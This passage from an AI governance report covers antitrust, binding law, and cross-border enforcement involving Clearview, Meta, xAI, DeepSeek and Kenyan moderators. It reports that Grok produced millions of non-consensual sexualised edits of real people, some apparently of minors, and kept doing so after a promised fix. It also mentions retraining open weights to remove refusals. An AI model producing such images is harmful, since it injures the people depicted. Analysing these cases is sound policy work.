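A good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and the society could not substitute its own view that competition was dangerous. An agreement to run the same safety tests is easier to defend, since companies can still compete on price, quality and speed. The White House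 accord, which the six companies signed eleven days after the subscribers sued, does not mention speed.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

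An exemption from competition law would give companies the most certainty, which matters because even a company that wins a competition case pays heavily to defend itself. But it could also protect meetings where the largest developers fix prices or write safety rules that only they can afford to meet. Guidance carries less of that risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law, and a similar statement could cover test results and incidents. But guidance would probably not protect an agreement to slow down development. A statute that required every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired.

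### The costs of making promises binding

In other industries, agreements with outside checks and penalties have tended to do better than those without, which is a reason to favour law. A law also covers companies that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. Critics of AI regulation point to several drawbacks, and past experience supports some of them.

A law may target the wrong thing. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to any threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, because a smaller model can be dangerous too. But low thresholds would burden small developers, which lack the lawyers and testing staff of the largest companies. SB 53's revenue limit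 spares most small developers that burden.

Law can also be slow. The part of the AI Act with the most to offer on fairness is its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. These will not apply until December 2027, because EU legislators approved a delay in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for supervision.

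A third concern is that companies will produce documents for the regulator without changing how they work, as American employers did under vague anti-discrimination laws. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without these checks, the Commission would mainly be fining companies for poor paperwork.

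Companies have responded to these laws in different ways. If their promises were only a way to avoid regulation, they should resist laws that impose the same duties. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code as complying with California's rules. Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, has personally helped to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law. Such opposition shows that signing a voluntary text is a poor guide to how a company's leaders will treat a binding one. It doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can support a duty but dislike how legislators wrote it.

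### What the record can prove so far

In the EU's first four months, the Commission showed that it will use its power to question the leading developers. It is not clear from this period that any model is safer. OpenAI tightened its test environments during that time, but it had other reasons to do so.

Because the Act binds every developer that sells in the EU, researchers cannot make the usual comparison between signers and non-signers. They will have to compare the same developers before and after August 2026. One useful measure would be the time between an incident and the company's report to the AI Office. RubyGems, where there was no report, gives a starting point. If delays shrink across many developers, including those without a public scandal, the threat of a fine is a likely reason. A rise in reports would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect more incidents or more honest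 reporting.

An order under Article 93 would provide stronger evidence that a legal duty had changed a model, because the AI Office could test the model, require a specific change and test it again.

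## Companies that work across many legal systems

A fine deters a company only if the authority that imposes it can collect the money. An AI company can sell in one country, keep its servers in a second and hire staff through contractors in a third, so a regulator may have power over only part of the business.

### Fines with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, collects photographs of faces from public websites without asking the people in them. Its software converts each face into a set of measurements. When police upload a picture of a suspect, it returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

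European regulators decided that this broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, or its British counterpart.

| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

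Clearview's penalties in euros add up to €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found that the company had paid none of it by April 2025. Six months later, according to noyb, Clearview was still ignoring the EU authorities and had not challenged their decisions in court.

The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the document through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Even if the decision had been delivered, Greek officials could not have collected the fine, because Clearview has no business in Europe from which to take the money. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce a European administrative fine. A 2021 study for the EU's data protection authorities had warned that such fines might be unenforceable abroad.

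Regulators have tried other routes. An Italian commissioner asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help to formally notify Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and threatened heavy fines for companies that work with it (Fortune, 2024). It also looked into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria because a criminal case could reach managers who travel to Europe.

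The company did contest the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to impose it. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). British law covers foreign companies whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges held that automated collection of images for later use can count as monitoring even if no human is watching, and that the law also covers a company whose customers do the monitoring.

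Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19–21 October 2026. One issue is whether work for foreign police forces falls outside British law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The press had reported no judgment by early December.

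Canadian courts have been firmer. Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, during a joint investigation by four privacy commissioners, and then argued that provinces where it no longer did business had no authority over it. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected this argument in February because the company was still collecting facial images of people in the province (*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, 2026). A Quebec court also ruled against Clearview this year, as did Alberta's appeal court on 4 December (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case.

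The investigation therefore ended Clearview's sales in Canada within months, but after more than five years of orders and appeals, there is no evidence that the company has deleted its photos of Canadians. Clearview lost little revenue by leaving a small market, but deleting the photos would damage the product it sells everywhere else.

Legal action in Illinois achieved more, because American courts can enforce the state's biometric privacy law against an American company. The ACLU and other civil rights groups sued Clearview there, and according to the ACLU, a 2022 consent order permanently barred the company from offering its database to most private businesses across the United States. Clearview also agreed to measures to stop collecting Illinois residents' faces and to block searches of those it already had. When British Columbia's commissioner asked about similar measures for the province,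 the company said it could not take them and gave no reason.

The company's former chief executive had argued, correctly, that a photo does not reveal whether someone is a French citizen. Although a photo does not reveal whether someone lives in Illinois either, the company attempted the Illinois measures, which were probably imperfect, when a court had power over it.

Clearview is an extreme case. Google, Amazon and Meta have offices and large revenues in the EU, and experts told Solomon that European enforcement has worked against such companies. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban gives regulators a clearer rule, but it doesn't give them a new way to collect fines from Clearview in New York.

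### Signing in one place and refusing in another

Large developers can't ignore the EU in this way, but they can choose which voluntary texts to accept. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). Meta had already accused the European Commission of stifling innovation (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

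Later that month xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, one of three in the code. The company said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

Both companies must still comply with the AI Act, and xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

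Meta and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the White House accord in 2026, neither of which deals with copyright or carries a penalty. Meta's record fits the explanation that companies sign whatever cannot hurt them. xAI's choice fits it less well, because the safety chapter it signed is detailed and backed by a regulator. xAI may simply have objected to the copyright rules, which affect the data it can use for training.

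### Different products for different countries

A developer can also comply with a country's strict rules by changing or withholding its product only there. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release Llama models that handle images in the EU, saying that regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025, citing competition law. Such decisions put pressure on legislators, because their citizens go without the product.

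Italy had more success with ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored service on 28 April with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In the same week OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The order probably contributed to that setting, although OpenAI may already have been planning it.

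Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, provides the best recent comparison. From late December 2025, users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

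Several governments reacted at almost the same time, using different powers. The table covers the period to early February 2026.

| Authority | First formal steps | What it had obtained |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: gave X 72 hours to report on its response | X admitted failings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts |
| European Commission | 8 January: ordered X to keep its documents; 26 January: opened an investigation | Preserved evidence, but no decision |
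| Indonesia | 10 January: blocked Grok | Written undertakings; access returned on 1 February under supervision |
| Malaysia | 11 January: blocked Grok | Extra safeguards; access returned on 23 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | 12 January: opened an investigation | Answers from X, but no decision |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: opened an investigation; 16 January: ordered xAI to stop | No penalty |

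On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where that was illegal.

Nobody can say which government caused the worldwide change, because at least five were acting by then and advertisers and app stores were also under pressure to respond. Grok continued to produce sexualised images after the announcement. Reuters reporters tested it in mid-January, telling it that the people in the photos had not consented, and received such images in 45 of 55 attempts. Two weeks later they received them in 29 of 43.

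Indonesia and Malaysia obtained undertakings within about three weeks, while the investigations in London and Brussels had not yet produced a decision. A block is fast because the government does not have to prove a breach first, but this also means it can block a chatbot whose political answers it dislikes. Determined users can get around a block with software that hides their location. An investigation takes longer but can end in a large fine and a reasoned decision that other companies have to take into account.

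The EU later closed a gap in its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect less than a year after the scandal, which is quick for the EU but too late to help women whose photographs Grok altered in January.

### Work done through contractors abroad

People in other countries do some of the work that makes AI systems safe. Some label examples of violence and abuse so that a model can learn to recognise them, and others remove such material from social networks. Most of them work for contractors, so the developer can say that it does not employ them.

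Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, did both kinds of work. In January 2023 TIME reported that its staff had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a safety filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the higher figure covered all its costs. The project neglected the welfare of the people doing the work, even though it was meant to make ChatGPT safer.

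Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022 over working conditions and the suppression of a union. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year, after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could proceed.

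Those rulings took more than two years to obtain and decided only where the moderators could sue, not whether they would win. During that time, a psychiatrist who examined 144 of the moderators for the case diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress in more than 80% of them.

Companies could also move the work, so a country that protects moderators strictly may lose the jobs to one that does not. Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, and by 2025 reporters had found moderators in Ghana doing similar work for Meta's contractor, with similar complaints. Kenyan legislators considered a bill that would make the local outsourcing firm responsible for workers' claims instead of its foreign client.

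The main international text on the problem is the *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct*, which dates from 1976 and covers a company's suppliers as well as its own staff. More than fifty governments have endorsed it. Under a 2023 revision, companies should also look for harm connected with the technology they develop. The guidelines are soft law but come with a complaints procedure:

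1. A union, campaign group or individual complains to a *national contact point*, an office that every endorsing government has to set up.
2. The office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination.
3. If it does, the office offers mediation, which the company can decline.
4. The office publishes a statement on the outcome, usually with recommendations. Some offices also state whether the company followed the guidelines.

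Kenya has not endorsed the guidelines, but the United States has, so moderators in Nairobi could complain about Meta to the American office. That office could not order Meta to pay them anything. The British office faced the same limit in a case against Gamma International, which sold surveillance software. It concluded that the company's approach to human rights did not meet the guidelines, but it could only make recommendations.

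In 2026 the OECD published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the guidelines to companies that supply, develop or use AI. *Due diligence* means looking for harm that a business may cause or contribute to, acting on it, checking the results, reporting them and helping to repair any damage. For example, before signing a labelling contract, a developer would ask how many hours a day workers will spend reading about abuse. It would then pay enough for shorter shifts and counselling, and later check whether the workers were becoming ill.

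The price a client pays matters because a contractor on a tight budget cannot provide counselling, however strict the client's code of conduct. The Bangladesh Accord also covered prices, but unions could enforce it through arbitration, which the OECD guidance does not offer. An EU law on supply-chain due diligence could add legal force, but legislators have narrowed it to very large companies and postponed it until 2029.

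### Chinese rules and models that anyone can download

American and Chinese developers build their models under different laws. Under China's Interim Measures of August 2023, companies must register public chatbots that could influence opinion. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can pass the required security assessment only if it avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and upholds "core socialist values". The first two aims also appear in the OECD and UNESCO texts. A Chinese developer can therefore satisfy its regulator with a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, a refusal that few people outside China would call transparent or fair.

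The two sides are closer on the most severe dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that a model should not cross. Zhang and colleagues see global convergence on such policies. For China this is partly a hope, since their paper recommends that Chinese regulators make them compulsory.

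In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's regulator was also dissatisfied, and new downloads stopped there in February. DeepSeek then revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to South Korea in April. A year after denying that it operated in Italy, DeepSeek gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be wrong.

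These measures applied to DeepSeek's app. The company had also published the weights of its R1 model, and anyone in Italy could still download them or use copies hosted by other companies. A regulator can ask those companies to remove their copies, but it cannot recall the ones on people's own computers.

People who download a model can also change the values its developer trained into it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Many people would consider that an improvement, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. Once a model runs on other people's machines, its developer can do little to keep a promise to monitor it or to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The developer, or a government with power over it, has its last chance to prevent misuse when the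 developer decides whether to publish the weights.

### The Brussels effect

One strict market can sometimes change a product for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*, after the EU's habit of setting rules that companies then follow everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
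- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- Its government chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules attach to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Making a separate version for each market is impractical or costs too much.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguished two effects, companies changing their products worldwide and other governments copying the law, and thought both were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the first especially from large American technology companies whose products counted as high-risk.

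How hard it is to make separate versions for different countries depends largely on how early in development the versions have to differ. A company may have to train a second model for the rest of the world if a rule concerns training data, but it can comply with a rule about an on-screen label by adding a setting for each country at the end.

In this invented example, compliance costs a company $50 million a year, and the company would lose another $80 million by also applying the rule outside the EU. A separate version costs $300 million if the company has to train another model, but only $2 million if it can add a filter. The table gives the company's yearly gain compared with leaving the EU, in millions of dollars.

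| Situation | Same product everywhere | Separate EU version | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rule, EU profit of $500 million | 370 | 150 | Follow the rule worldwide |
| Filter rule, EU profit of $500 million | 370 | 448 | Follow it only in the EU |
| Training rule, EU profit of $100 million | −30 | −250 | Leave the EU |

Clearview is a more extreme case of the company in the last row. It earns nothing in the EU, so the prospect of European sales gives it no reason to change.

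The events of 2025 and 2026 fit this reasoning fairly well. Companies kept the easier changes local, including the age check for ChatGPT in Italy and part of X's restriction on Grok. Safety frameworks are harder to vary by market, since a developer usually trains one leading model for all its markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code, which requires such a framework, and each publishes a single one that covers its models worldwide. Yet these companies wrote their first frameworks before the AI Act existed, so the EU partly adopted their practice and made it compulsory.

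Other governments have also borrowed from the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, adds duties for high-impact uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, which would help with the problem Greece had in New York. But the maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China developed its own rules for marking AI-made content, and has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025, eleven months before the EU's duty began.

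Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about high-risk products is still untested because the EU has postponed its duties for these products. The delay also weakens one of Bradford's conditions, because companies are less likely to redesign a product for the whole world if they think the EU may soften the rules before they apply.

### How much needs a global agreement

A single jurisdiction can change how AI companies operate without a global agreement. Illinois restricted Clearview's business in all fifty states, and Italy got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. Both had leverage, because Clearview is an American company and OpenAI wanted Italian customers. A government without such leverage achieves little, as Greece found.

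An agreement between the EU and the United States would be enough for Greece to collect its fine from Clearview, without a global treaty. The Greek tax authority told Solomon that the obstacle was the lack of bilateral agreements under which countries recognise and enforce each other's fines. The US government, however, has recently been more inclined to defend its technology companies against European penalties. The Kenyan moderators needed only a court willing to hear them. A wider agreement would do more for future moderators, by making it harder for companies to move the work to a country with weaker protection.

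The case for a global agreement is much stronger when a system can harm people in a country where nobody sells it. A government can ban a dangerous model, but someone who downloaded the weights abroad can still use it to attack that country's hospitals. If a government slows its own developers, foreign ones may carry on. Anthropic pointed to this weakness when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

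Even then, an agreement would not have to include every country at first. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and the evidence from other fields slightly favours treaties with few members. A treaty without those two countries would not cover most frontier training, even if a hundred others signed it. Neither government joined the call for mandatory testing in September 2026.
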